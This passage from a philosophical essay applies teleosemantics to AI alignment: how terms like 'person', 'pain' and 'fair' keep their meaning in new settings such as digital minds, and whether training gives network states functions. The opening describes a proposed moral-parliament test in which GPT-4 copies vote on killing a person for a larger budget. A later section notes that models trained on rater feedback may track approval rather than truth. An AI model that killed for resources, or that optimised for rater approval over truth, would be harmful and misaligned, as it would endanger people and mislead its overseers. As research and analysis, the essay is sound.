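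Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. In a simple test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 might play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give them invented evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. A single vote against would prevent the killing.

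A parliament like this could keep a doubtful theory about the meaning of "fair" from changing what the AI does. It works best where doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that doing nothing is sometimes unsafe, as in highway driving. It would also be unsafe in the village, because nobody eats if the parliament's members cannot agree on how to divide the grain.

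## Environments in which the normal conditions no longer hold

Even if people agreed on which history gives "health" or "fair" its function, a powerful AI could make the world very different from the one in which that history took place. A term can keep its content when Millikan's normal conditions no longer hold, but an AI would still have to apply it to things that earlier users never encountered.

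### Three kinds of novelty

Biologists speak of evolutionary mismatch when an organism's environment differs in some important way from the one it is adapted to. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as any change in the environment that stops a trait from performing its function or makes it do so less well. On this definition, a mismatch can benefit the organism. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. Where there are no cats, these mechanisms can't perform their function, but the mice are better off.

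For value terms, three kinds of change matter, and teleosemantics gives a different result for each.

| What has changed | Example | What the term refers to |
|---|---|---|
| The old referent still exists, but its signs are different | A doctor detects disease with a scan instead of by a patient's complexion | The same thing as before |
| Properties that always occurred together now occur separately | A body performs well but cannot repair itself | One of the properties, if it alone explains past successes; otherwise there are several candidates |
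| Nothing plays the old role | There are no cats for a mouse to escape from | The same kind of thing as before, but there are no examples of it |

Teleosemantics works best when the change is in the signs of the thing represented. If someone moved Dretske's magnetic bacteria from the northern hemisphere to the southern, where magnetic north lies upward, they would swim toward the oxygen that kills them. On Millikan's reading, which Cofnas adopts, their inner state would still be about the direction of oxygen-free water, but it would be false.

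In a human example from Cofnas, people seem to like green, open land near clear water because such places were once safe to live in. Suburban lawns exaggerate these features, and owners keep the grass green with herbicides, one of which is associated with miscarriage. If the attraction represents a place as safe, it is now often mistaken. An AI trying to give people what the attraction represents would look for safe places rather than greener lawns.

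When nothing plays the old role, a term can keep its meaning without applying to anything. "Famine" would still mean famine in a world where nobody could go hungry, and nobody would want famine back. "Courage" is a harder case because people might regret losing what it refers to. Suppose people used the word to pick out those who would face danger for others, and an AI then removed all danger. Teleosemantics might imply that nobody could act courageously any more, but it wouldn't settle whether the AI should leave some danger in the world or whether people should find something else to admire.

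People can mistake a new description of something for its disappearance. Someone who learns that the world consists of atoms may conclude that it has no room for love or even for people. Arbital suggests that human desires evolved to respond to the brain's own way of representing other people, so imagining a collection of atoms does not trigger those desires. It compares this person to a diamond maximizer that cares only about carbon atoms that have no parts. On a teleosemantic account, "people" referred to certain collections of atoms all along, so the person has lost nothing of value.

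### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital uses carbon-14 to show what can happen when a new theory divides what the old one treated as one thing. Once a diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can tell that a carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, because it has two extra neutrons. The agent then has to decide whether the atom counts as carbon. Arbital considers this exactly analogous to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, but a teleosemanticist can treat the two questions differently.

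People used the concept of carbon to predict what a substance would do, such as whether it would burn, harden iron or scratch glass. These effects depend on how the atoms bond, which depends on the number of protons and hardly at all on the number of neutrons. About one natural carbon atom in a hundred is carbon-13, which has one extra neutron, and the diamonds people used in the past were no less useful for containing it. For a given number of protons, the number of neutrons makes almost no difference to whether the concept works. So carbon-14 is carbon, and a crystal of it with the right bonds is diamond.

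Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that wanted diamonds to last should therefore build them from another isotope, but the decay doesn't show that the atoms weren't carbon beforehand.

In Arbital's chimpanzee example, everyone knows the relevant facts. Chimpanzees can work out how to achieve goals and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language (they can't put one phrase inside another without limit). If people use "person" to pick out someone who can make a promise, chimpanzees are not persons, because past promises worked only between individuals who could understand them.

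The reference of "person" is harder to settle when people use the term to decide whom to protect. Most of the people a community protected could suffer, could return help and belonged to the community. Any of these properties might explain why the practice benefited those who followed it. A few cases separate these properties, since enemies suffer but do not belong, and infants cannot yet return help. These cases may suggest that communities lasted because they protected their own members. "Person" might then exclude both chimpanzees and foreigners, which few people would accept.

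Either several candidates remain, or history picks out one that people reject. Either way, someone must decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Arbital similarly notes that any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities implicitly settles whether chimpanzees count, so rebinding the word decides a question of value. It suggests that researchers might separate the task of carrying a goal over to the clear cases, as if carbon-12 were the only isotope of carbon, from the task of making the agent recognize borderline cases and ask about them.

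### Digital minds

Suppose that a computer program reproduces the workings of a human brain neuron by neuron and reports that it is in pain. Nearly everyone people comforted in the past had both living neurons and a brain organized in a certain way. The program may be in pain if the concept of pain refers to that organization, but it is not in pain if the concept refers to something that requires living neurons.

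If we prefer the least detailed explanation of why comforting people worked, the content is probably the organization alone, because the biological details seem to add little. If the content includes every specific and proximate normal condition, it may also require neurons. Health raised the same difficulty when patients could have performance without repair, or repair without performance, but an AI could at least observe how those patients fared. Observing the program would not help, because it would behave the same way on either reading.

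David Papineau argued in *Thinking About Consciousness* (2002) that concepts such as pain are vague when applied to a silicon duplicate of a human being, because nothing in people's earlier use of these concepts determines whether they apply. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) raises several problems with the argument and concludes that it fails. *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* takes a position in between. It describes two people, Alice and Bob, whose disagreement about a software system it argues is about how human concepts relate to the system, not about the system itself. There may still be a correct answer, and a teleosemanticist could accept this because the history of a concept can give it a definite referent that neither Alice nor Bob has worked out.

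Knowing more about the program might not reveal whether "pain" applies to it. Some materialists hold that the concepts people use to think about their own experiences have few or no logical connections to physical concepts, even though experiences are physical. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* describes this view as dualism about concepts but not about the world. If these materialists are right, nobody could deduce from a complete description of the program that "pain" applies to it. And if the reference of "pain" is indeterminate, how much the program's interests matter morally may be indeterminate too.

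Copying raises a different problem, even for someone who is sure that a digital mind is a person. Suppose a digital person borrows money, promises to repay it and then makes a copy of itself. The original and the copy both remember making the promise. In the past, whoever remembered making a promise also had the promiser's body and was the one others could hold to it.

The function of the concept "person" still rules out some answers to who owes a debt after a digital person is copied. If copying canceled the debt, nobody would lend to digital people. But lending could continue if both copies owed the whole sum, if each owed half, or if the debt went to whoever kept the money. The old use of "person" doesn't determine which arrangement applies, so the copies and their lenders would have to choose one, as Peter and Paul had to choose between two ways of sharing out the hunting and the fire.

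### Functions for things that never existed before

Critics of teleosemantics have long argued that it cannot explain thoughts about anything new. If content comes from selection, it seems people should be able to think about food and predators but not about microwave ovens. Millikan answers that a mechanism with a long history can give functions to new products.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates relational functions with the octopus. A mechanism that evolved to produce camouflage in octopuses has the relational function of producing a pattern that matches the background, whatever the background is. When an octopus settles on a yellow plastic crate, the mechanism has the function of producing a yellow pattern. Millikan calls this an adapted function. The pattern has the derived function of hiding the octopus against the crate, even if no octopus has ever hidden against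 yellow plastic before.

Millikan points out that producing devices sometimes work under abnormal conditions and make products that cannot perform their functions. If the light misleads an octopus and it turns green, the green pattern still has the function of hiding it, even though it fails to. Error is therefore possible even the first time something new is used.

Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that derived functions follow from the existence of relational functions, and are not an extra clause that Millikan added to rescue the theory, as some philosophers believe. Saying that the mechanism should now produce yellow just describes its general function with the background specified. Roloff accepts that the new item must come from a mechanism that already has a function, since a trait that appeared by accident would have no function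 to pass on.

Roloff applies this to "democracy". People plausibly have mechanisms whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, such a mechanism produces a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracy. Roloff concludes that the problem of novel contents disappears.

Derived functions explain how a new concept can be about something, but they don't always explain what it is about. Someone who first learns of democracy by hearing about ancient Athens encounters majority voting, public debate, officials chosen by lot and the exclusion of women and slaves, all at once. A mechanism with the function of forming a concept of "whatever this is" doesn't determine which of these features matter. Shea raised the same difficulty about learning to recognize a loon's song. It is worse for democracy because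 people disagree about what makes something an example of it.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, add selection among connections in the brain as a second source of new functions. They describe a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection makes the rat try to eat red things and another makes it try to eat blue things. Only the first leads to food, so the brain keeps it and eliminates the second. On the usual consumer-based account, activity in the surviving connection now represents that something is edible, even if no earlier rat encountered this kind of food.

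This relies on Garson's view that selection doesn't require copying. One objection is that this view would wrongly make hardness a function of rocks on a beach, because hard rocks outlast soft ones. The reply is that the rocks don't compete, since one rock's erosion doesn't affect whether the others survive, whereas connections in the brain do affect one another's survival.

New environments can also produce functions that conflict with older ones. Dopamine normally helps the brain reinforce behavior that has led to a reward. Cocaine releases dopamine directly, so the brain reinforces taking cocaine whether or not it does the person any good. Garson and Papineau say the resulting behavior has the function of obtaining cocaine, but Roloff argues that the reinforced connections still have functions derived from the normal learning system. An AI trying to serve an addict's craving could draw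 opposite conclusions from these accounts. Garson and Papineau's account implies that the craving succeeds when the person gets the drug. One could argue from Roloff's account that it fails even then, because the system that produced it evolved to lead people to things that benefit them.

Millikan's later work describes how a learner might notice that a new concept covers too much. In an example from Garson and Papineau, someone uses a single concept for both cotton candy and fiberglass insulation. The person tastes one and judges that the stuff is sweet, then tastes the other and judges that it isn't. The contradiction leads them to drop the concept or divide it into two.

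"Person" might divide in the same way, into those who can keep a promise and those whom others must not hurt. A chimpanzee could then belong only to the second group. Dividing the concept removes the contradiction and makes the remaining disagreement easier to state, but people still have to decide who belongs in the second group.

### Democracy, virtue and desires no one has had

A concept could also get its content from simpler concepts, as "unicorn" seems to from "horse" and "horn". If an AI engineered a horse with a single horn, "unicorn" could then apply to it. A theory that relies only on past encounters may imply that "unicorn" refers to nothing, which is true so far, but a history without unicorns would not determine whether the concept applies to the new animal.

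"Democracy" might similarly mean a system in which the people who live under a government choose it by equal votes. This definition extends easily to countries that did not exist when someone learned the word. But it includes "people", so it is unclear wherever that concept is unclear. If a digital person makes a thousand copies before an election, the definition doesn't settle whether they each get a vote or share one.

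Building concepts from simpler ones raises its own problems. Few people can give a definition of democracy that survives counterexamples, and someone with a mistaken definition still seems to be thinking about democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argue that almost no everyday concepts are built this way unless we accept one of two doctrines they reject: that there is a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, or that the meaning of each concept depends on all the others. Other philosophers are unconvinced, but nobody has a complete account of how people think about democracy or virtue.

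Virtue may have had a selected referent after all, if calling someone virtuous helped people choose trustworthy neighbors and leaders. Different societies needed different traits, so the concept might have a relational function, like that of the octopus's skin, of picking out whatever traits make a person reliable in the speaker's surroundings. Among digital people, virtue could then include restraint in copying oneself, even though no earlier moralist considered this. This is a speculative extension of Millikan's theory, and it works only if the relation stays fixed. If a society came to admire independence more than reliability, it would be changing the relation, and its members could not use the concept's function to decide whether they should.

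New desires are a harder test for Papineau's early theory, on which a desire's content is the effect it was selected for producing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree when the stars are bright, wearing carrots for horns and half cabbages for breasts. Probably nobody has ever had this desire. If someone formed it now for the first time, it would have no history of selection, and therefore no content on a theory that assigns content to whole desires.

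Other desires are a problem for teleosemantics even if people have them often. Wanting rain tomorrow does nothing to make it rain. Wanting to smoke does help cause smoking, but natural selection wouldn't have favored the desire for that reason.

Papineau could reply that common desires and beliefs get their content first and give content to the concepts in them, which people can then recombine. The desire to dance around the tree would get its content from "dance", "tree" and so on. An objection in the encyclopedia is that Papineau would have to justify treating some thoughts as combinations and others, such as the belief that there is food in the fridge, as wholes. Theories that start with simple concepts avoid this problem and also suit an AI better, since people's wishes about the future are mostly new. The wish that no digital mind should ever suffer can have content before any digital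 mind exists, although its content is only as definite as the content of "mind" and "suffer".

### Can a concept be extended without limit?

Some alignment researchers have argued that it may be impossible to learn a concept from clear examples and then extend it both usefully and safely. In their setting, which resembles the diamond vault, people answer a yes-or-no question about easy cases, and a procedure uses their answers and the internal workings of a predictive model to answer the question about harder cases.

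Let C be the set of all cases in which the question has an answer, and let E₀ be the easy ones. The researchers suppose that the procedure meets two guarantees:

- **Safety:** it never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- **Generalization:** if it starts from any set E of easy cases smaller than C, it answers yes to at least one case outside E.

The safety guarantee ensures that each new yes is correct, so the procedure can add the case to its examples and run again on the larger set E₁. Repeating this produces a growing series, E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ and so on. A fixed point is a set that the procedure cannot enlarge, and the generalization guarantee implies that C is the only such set. At the fixed point, the procedure would answer every case correctly, however strange, after starting from a few ordinary examples.

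The researchers find this hard to believe. When people meet something very unfamiliar, they often revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. The examples contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear how the procedure could have learned enough about human values to extend the concept as people would want. A procedure that stopped early would face the same difficulty, because it would have to identify which cases would make people revise the concept.

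The researchers present this incomplete argument as a step toward proving that such a procedure is impossible. They assume that every case in C has a true answer, that the safety guarantee holds without exception and that someone can always find another predictive model whose workings help with the remaining cases. They do not show that the series ever reaches the fixed point.

Critics have replied to each part of the argument. One gives an example in which the procedure improves forever without learning anything of interest. Suppose it classifies essays by topic, and in each round it learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Each round lets it classify new cases, but none of them is a harder essay.

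Another reply is that errors accumulate. If each of 5,000 new answers independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all were correct would be less than 1%. The researchers suggested checking the answers with several models trained on different kinds of sensor data. A critic answered that such models might still make the same mistakes, since all their data comes from the same world.

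Several critics pointed out that a procedure cannot create information by training on its own answers. The researchers agreed, and said this was why the consequence looked absurd. But the original examples might contain more information than people realize, in which case the repeated rounds would only be extracting it slowly.

The most useful reply for value terms is that the meaning of C may change during the argument. C begins as a set of cases with definite answers but later seems to include cases in which people would have to revise the concept. A procedure could leave these later cases unanswered and still be useful. For instance, it could help people keep a diamond safe without deciding whether a diamond that someone took apart and reassembled is the same one.

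The researchers respond that a system needs knowledge of human values even to find the cases it should leave unanswered. They imagine a surgical plan that would turn a dog into its mirror image. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and an animal's body can generally use only one of them. The mirrored dog would have perfectly formed organs but would starve, because it could not live on any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. A system that had learned to ignore an object's position and rotation might also ignore mirroring, and so overlook the harm to the dog.

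Teleosemantics offers a partial answer, because a concept's history includes what made past judgments useful as well as which labels were applied. Judging an animal healthy was useful when its body could live on the food around it. The mirrored dog's body cannot, although the dog resembles a healthy one in nearly every other way. An AI could also list the properties that explain a concept's past successes equally well, and decline to answer when only some of them apply to a new case. Under this rule, it would call carbon-14 carbon and leave open whether the brain simulation is in pain.

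The rule works only for distinctions that the AI's model can represent. A veterinarian who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would not list them, and would confidently call the mirrored dog healthy.

### What to do when history leaves the answer open

An AI could fall back on asking people, but after its world model changes it may be unable to find them, just as the diamond maximizer might be unable to find its programmers. If the AI has only adopted a new physics, teleosemantics can help, because "people" still refers to the same individuals and the AI can look for whoever filled that role in its records.

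Digital minds are a harder case because an AI cannot ask everyone concerned whether digital minds are people without first deciding whether to ask the digital minds. If it leaves them out, the only voters are those who might gain from excluding them. If it includes them and counts every copy, anyone who can make enough copies can win the vote. Asking people is still better than letting the AI choose a referent by itself, but someone has to decide who votes on grounds other than the vote itself.

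The AI could instead choose only plans whose results count as good on every remaining reading of the term. Even if nobody knows exactly which arrangements of matter are persons, the AI can make sure that nothing resembling a person falls into a volcano. This is the safest rule while the doubtful cases are still in the future, since the AI can, for example, avoid creating digital minds of uncertain status. Once a million of them exist and ask not to be switched off, leaving them running and switching them off could each be seriously wrong on some reading, so no plan is clearly good.

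Another approach is to infer people's attitudes to new things from their known values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that we can confidently predict that a stranger does not want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if they have never seen one. We infer this from the stranger's interest in staying healthy. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will value being vaccinated.

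De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o) plus its effects on other outcomes xᵢ that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

The impact of o on x is the expected value of x given o minus its expected value without o. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to someone, not having it is worth 0, and they think a vaccine would lower their risk from 10% to 2%. If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for them, it is worth −2 − (−10) = 8.

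This method can handle many new features of an unfamiliar world. An owner who has never thought about mirror images wants the dog to live, so the AI can infer that the owner would reject the operation. But the method only extends values from ends to means. It depends on r, the things people value for their own sake, and does not determine what the terms for those ends refer to. If someone intrinsically values that no person suffers, the AI cannot work out their attitude to a suffering program until it knows whether the program is a person.

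It also leaves open how an AI should treat desires that rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think smoking is harmless. If the answer is no, the AI has begun to defer to idealized reflection, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully.

Idealized reflection could in principle answer questions that history does not, including how to treat chimpanzees and digital minds, but it needs a standard for good thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories defining content by what thinkers would agree on under ideal conditions also rely on a notion of normal functioning, because conditions are not ideal if a thinker is psychotic. The history of selection can help to supply that notion for human beings. But if a digital person has edited their own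 mind to feel no doubt or regret, there may be no history that determines whether that mind is working properly, and so no agreed way to tell whether their considered opinion should count.

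## Whether training gives an AI's own value representations a function

Training shapes an AI system step by step, so the system has a history even though it didn't evolve. If that history is the right kind, a network's internal states could have functions of their own. A state could then be about suffering regardless of what its developers take it to mean.

### What gradient descent keeps, and why

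Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. The network produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and the algorithm adjusts each weight (the strength of a connection) in the direction that reduces the loss. If s is the full list of weights, L the loss and η the size of the step, the rule is

s → s − η∇L.

Consider a single connection. Suppose a unit is active (a = 1) when a story describes someone in pain, and the network has to predict whether another character will comfort that person (y = 1 if so). The prediction is ŷ = wa, where w is the weight, and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)². The rule becomes

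w → w − η(ŷ − y)a.

If w starts at 0.2 and η is 0.5, one story in which comfort follows pain raises w to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.8. A story in which the unit is inactive leaves w unchanged. The connection becomes strong because the unit's activity accompanied comfort in past examples. This is close to Wright's idea that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) classifies gradient descent as a kind of selection that needs neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. Arthur's example is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to spell a given phrase. If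 each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes, still with only one lock.

A network's weights vary partly at random during training because each step uses a random sample of the data. Poor settings change quickly because their gradients are large, and good ones change slowly. But a setting can also last without being good, because gradients can be small where the network performs badly, and a connection from a unit that is never active keeps its initial random weight. A teleosemanticist should therefore assign functions only to connections that training built up or preserved because of their effects.

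Arthur accepts that the variation is not purely random, since the gradient directs it, and compares this to selective breeding. The direction matters more to philosophers than to biologists. In natural selection, a variant has to exist and do well before it can spread, whereas the algorithm in the example set the weight to 0.6 before the network had used that value. A critic could say that nothing was selected for what it had done. But the size and direction of the step depended on what the unit had been doing when the story came up, and later steps would have reversed the increase if it had made the predictions worse.

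Whether training can give a network's value representations a function depends on the theory. Neander's definition of function requires genes, so it excludes networks. Millikan's requires copying, and each set of weights can hardly be called a copy of the last. Garson requires only that some items persist while competing ones disappear, and Shea accepts learning from feedback as a source of functions. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, likewise accepts histories of learning as well as selection.

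The comparison with animal brains favors the broader theories. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the theory of neural group selection, on which a brain selects first among connections and then among groups of neurons. It compares this with training a large network, where gradient descent starts from random weights, amplifies the useful patterns and shrinks the others. Reinforcement learning is even closer to how an animal learns by trial and error. The model produces varied answers and the ones that earn a reward become more likely, so an answer succeeds before it is retained, as eating red things did for the rat.

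The case for calling training a source of functions is therefore fairly good, but *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out a limit. Teleosemantics explains what states are about in a system that already uses them to guide its behavior, so it can't also explain how such a system first arises. A network starts with random weights, and its history of selection may not determine at which training step it began to represent anything.

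### Functions about text and functions about the world

A language model spends much of its training predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whatever is happening in the world. This suggests that training gives the model's states functions that concern only text.

Neural networks that process text turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory, 2026) applies Millikan's theory to one algorithm that produces embeddings and concludes that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding of "suffering" describes where the word appears, not pain itself. This conclusion may not carry over to the states that a large model computes later, when it combines the words of a whole passage.

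Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have states about the world. They think such a state needs a causal link to what it is about that carries information, and a history that gives the state the function of carrying that information. The link can run through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and a language model is connected to it through other people in the same way.

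Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from the ultimate functions that predicting tokens serves. Training on human feedback can supply an ultimate function that concerns the world, because the people who rank the answers are told to prefer truthful ones. A false answer then fails to do what training shaped the model to do. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function, which would disappear when the conversation ended.

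The argument needs two additions before it applies to a value term. First, it must rule out that the term's content is what raters approve of rather than what is true, since raters reward answers they believe are true. Second, it must explain what individual states inside the model are about, which a function of the whole model, such as giving true answers, does not by itself determine. Shea's account could supply the second addition. On that account, a state represents pain if the model answers questions about patients correctly because the state correlates with their pain, and this explains the rewards. But the rewards must then have depended on whether the patients were in pain, and developers have no automatic check for suffering comparable to testing whether a program runs.

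Giving a model more senses would not settle what its representations are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's states for words would be closely tied to its states for sights and sounds, but those ties would only connect representations to each other. A match in structure isn't enough either, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, some mapping exists between almost any two sets of things. They make this point even though they describe evidence that language models arrange color words much as the colors themselves are arranged.

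Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the grounding problem remains unsolved, because a list of conditions, such as causal links and selection history, is only another description, and language can produce only concepts about grounding. This objection seems to confuse a theory of grounding with grounding itself. Even if the list is only a description, a system that meets its conditions could have grounded representations, just as a stomach that fits a description of digestion digests food.

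Another response is to define functions without appeal to training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that could withstand seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it formed plates that resisted cracking. Forming these plates was therefore the minerals' function, although the Romans couldn't have conceived of them. The proposal suits researchers who study a network to find out why it succeeds or fails at its present job.

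The deployers' intentions are less help in giving a function to a component that has never done what they hoped. Suppose a hospital deploys a model to find patients who are suffering, and the relevant state tracks only how often they complain. The system is failing at its job, and any contribution the state makes to that job comes from tracking complaints rather than suffering. The deployers' intentions therefore don't seem to make the state about suffering.

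### Optimized to reflect

Demski's version of teleosemantics avoids the dispute over what counts as selection, because any process that optimizes a symbol to reflect something accurately can give it meaning. *Teleosemantics!* uses this to explain why a map is about a city but the city is not about the map. The map and the city carry equal information about each other, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city.

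The essay contrasts this with the view that a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of their surroundings. The picture is still about their surroundings, and Demski doubts that this requires the person to have enough true beliefs.

By this standard, gradient descent can give a network's states meaning if it optimized them to reflect something. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (Demski 2025) distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if an optimizer shaped it, and structurally optimized if the hypothesis that it was optimized predicts its features well, whether or not it was.

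The historical and structural readings give different results in rare cases where a pattern forms by chance. Somewhere in the universe, atoms of gas have probably drifted for an instant into the shape "1+1=2". The pattern means nothing on the historical reading, because nothing arranged the atoms, but it does mean something on the structural reading, because the hypothesis that an author arranged them predicts their positions very well. Demski finds both readings reasonable and treats the matter as a choice.

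In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss how to make the structural reading more precise. John suggests that data looks optimized for an objective if the shortest program that generates it works by searching for whatever scores best on that objective. The weights of a network trained to play Go are an example, because a description of the network and its training goal, plus some random noise, is probably much shorter than a list of the weights.

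If a goal predicts a network's weights, that might show that the network is optimized for something, but it would often leave open what. If raters approved of exactly the answers that were true, "maximize truth" and "maximize approval" would predict the weights equally well. Someone who relies on the network's training history, rather than its structure alone, can at least ask whether truth or approval caused the rewards.

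### Swampman

The best-known freak case comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined particles colliding by chance in a swamp and forming an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, could take Davidson's place without his closest friends noticing. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood. If content also comes from functions, he has no beliefs or desires about anything.

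Many people find this incredible, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that part of it should be uncontroversial. Swampman can't remember Davidson's past, and if he thinks he is going home to his wife, he is wrong, because he has no wife. If Putnam is right about water, some of Swampman's other words may also lack their usual referents, whether or not teleosemantics is true. It is harder to accept that none of his thoughts could be true or false.

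Neander replies that intuition is unreliable here. In nature, nothing so intricately organized arises without selection or design, so people have learned to infer functions from how a thing looks, and they do the same in an imaginary case where the inference fails. Dretske tries to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of gas. Nothing designed the gauge to measure gas, so it isn't broken, though it is tempting to call it that.

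Conscious experience makes this reply harder to extend to minds. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that looks like a thought about something. Dretske accepts the consequence that Swampman has no conscious experience. A teleosemanticist who thinks experience depends only on the brain's present state has to say either that Swampman can have the sensation without anything seeming red to him, or that how things seem to him can't be true or false in the ordinary way.

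Millikan and Neander also argue that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant because their theory is about what content really is, just as chemistry is about what water really is. If a lake of XYZ, a different chemical that behaves like water, turned up, people might call it water and be mistaken. Similarly, Swampman could appear to have thoughts without having any. Papineau replies, in Demski's summary, that a naturalistic theory only has to account for what actually exists. The mere idea of a chemical like XYZ is no argument against the claim that water is H₂O.

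David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson deny that teleosemanticists can use the comparison with water. One reason to doubt the comparison is that every thinker people have met had both a complex organization and a history of selection. These samples therefore don't settle whether "thought" refers to the organization or the history, just as healthy patients left performance and repair untested. Papineau's reply is safest while nobody can build a mind with an unusual history.

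Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, defines function without appeal to history. Nanay mainly objects that the historical theory is circular. It defines my heart's function by what earlier hearts did, but something seems to count as a heart because of its function. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that biologists can trace a line of descent first and then divide it where selection for an effect began or ended. On Nanay's alternative, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness in possible situations close enough to the actual one. A stopped heart and Swampman's heart therefore both have the function of pumping, because pumping would help keep their owners alive.

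What counts as close enough depends on what one is trying to explain, so functions do too. Nanay also restricts the theory to simple representations that guide actions, such as the one that sets a person's grip as they reach for a cup, and excludes beliefs, thoughts and desires. The theory can therefore account for the representation that guides Swampman's reach for the cup, but not for his concept of suffering. A neural network also has no fitness in the biological sense, so anyone applying the definition to an AI would have to replace fitness with something else, and that choice would partly determine the content of the AI's representations.

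### Identical weights, different histories

A chance duplicate of an AI would arise if a fault filled a disk with random bits that happened to match the weights of a trained model. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the probability is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion. The duplicate would answer every question as the trained model does. On a historical theory, though, the trained model may have a state that represents suffering, while the same state in the duplicate represents nothing. On a structural theory, both states represent the same thing. On the deployment account, the duplicate's states would get functions as soon as someone started using it.

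An engineer makes an ordinary copy of a model because the original worked, so the copy inherits a history much as an organism does.

Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts might quickly acquire meaning, because his brain would start correcting them against his surroundings. A duplicate AI whose weights stay fixed could not acquire meaning this way, unless learning from examples in a prompt is enough.

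Identical networks can also differ in history in a less fanciful way. Suppose two laboratories train the same network to judge whether patients are suffering, using the same starting weights and the same cases in the same order. One laboratory bases the rewards on careful follow-up of the patients, and the other bases them on a rater's opinion. If the rater happens to be right every time, the two networks receive the same rewards and end up with the same weights. On a historical theory, the first network's state could be about suffering and the second's about the rater's opinion.

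Examining the networks could not reveal this difference, so anyone who interprets a model by this theory needs its training records as well as its weights. A critic will ask what the difference amounts to, since both networks will respond identically to the next patient. If that patient hides the pain and both networks answer "not suffering", the first has made a mistake, while the second's state may have matched what a rater would think. The weights are enough to predict an AI's behavior, but its history matters for deciding whether the behavior is an error. Deployment functions are a rival way to decide that.

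### Testing for representations in a network

Researchers have developed tests that don't require a full theory of content. The best known come from a 2023 paper by Harding, *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both discuss its three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

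- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding had linguistic properties in mind, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A researcher tests for information by training a probe to read the property from the activations. To test for use, the researcher changes the activations from "singular" to "plural" and checks whether the network now writes "are" instead of "is". To test for misrepresentation, the researcher would look for a sentence in which the activations encode a singular noun as plural, or the reverse, and the network also writes the wrong verb form.

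Networks often pass the first test. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments in which probes of models trained only on text could predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. The predictions were better than chance, and they were more accurate for larger models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate probing with Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes could read the positions of the pieces from its activations, although the network was never given the board positions.

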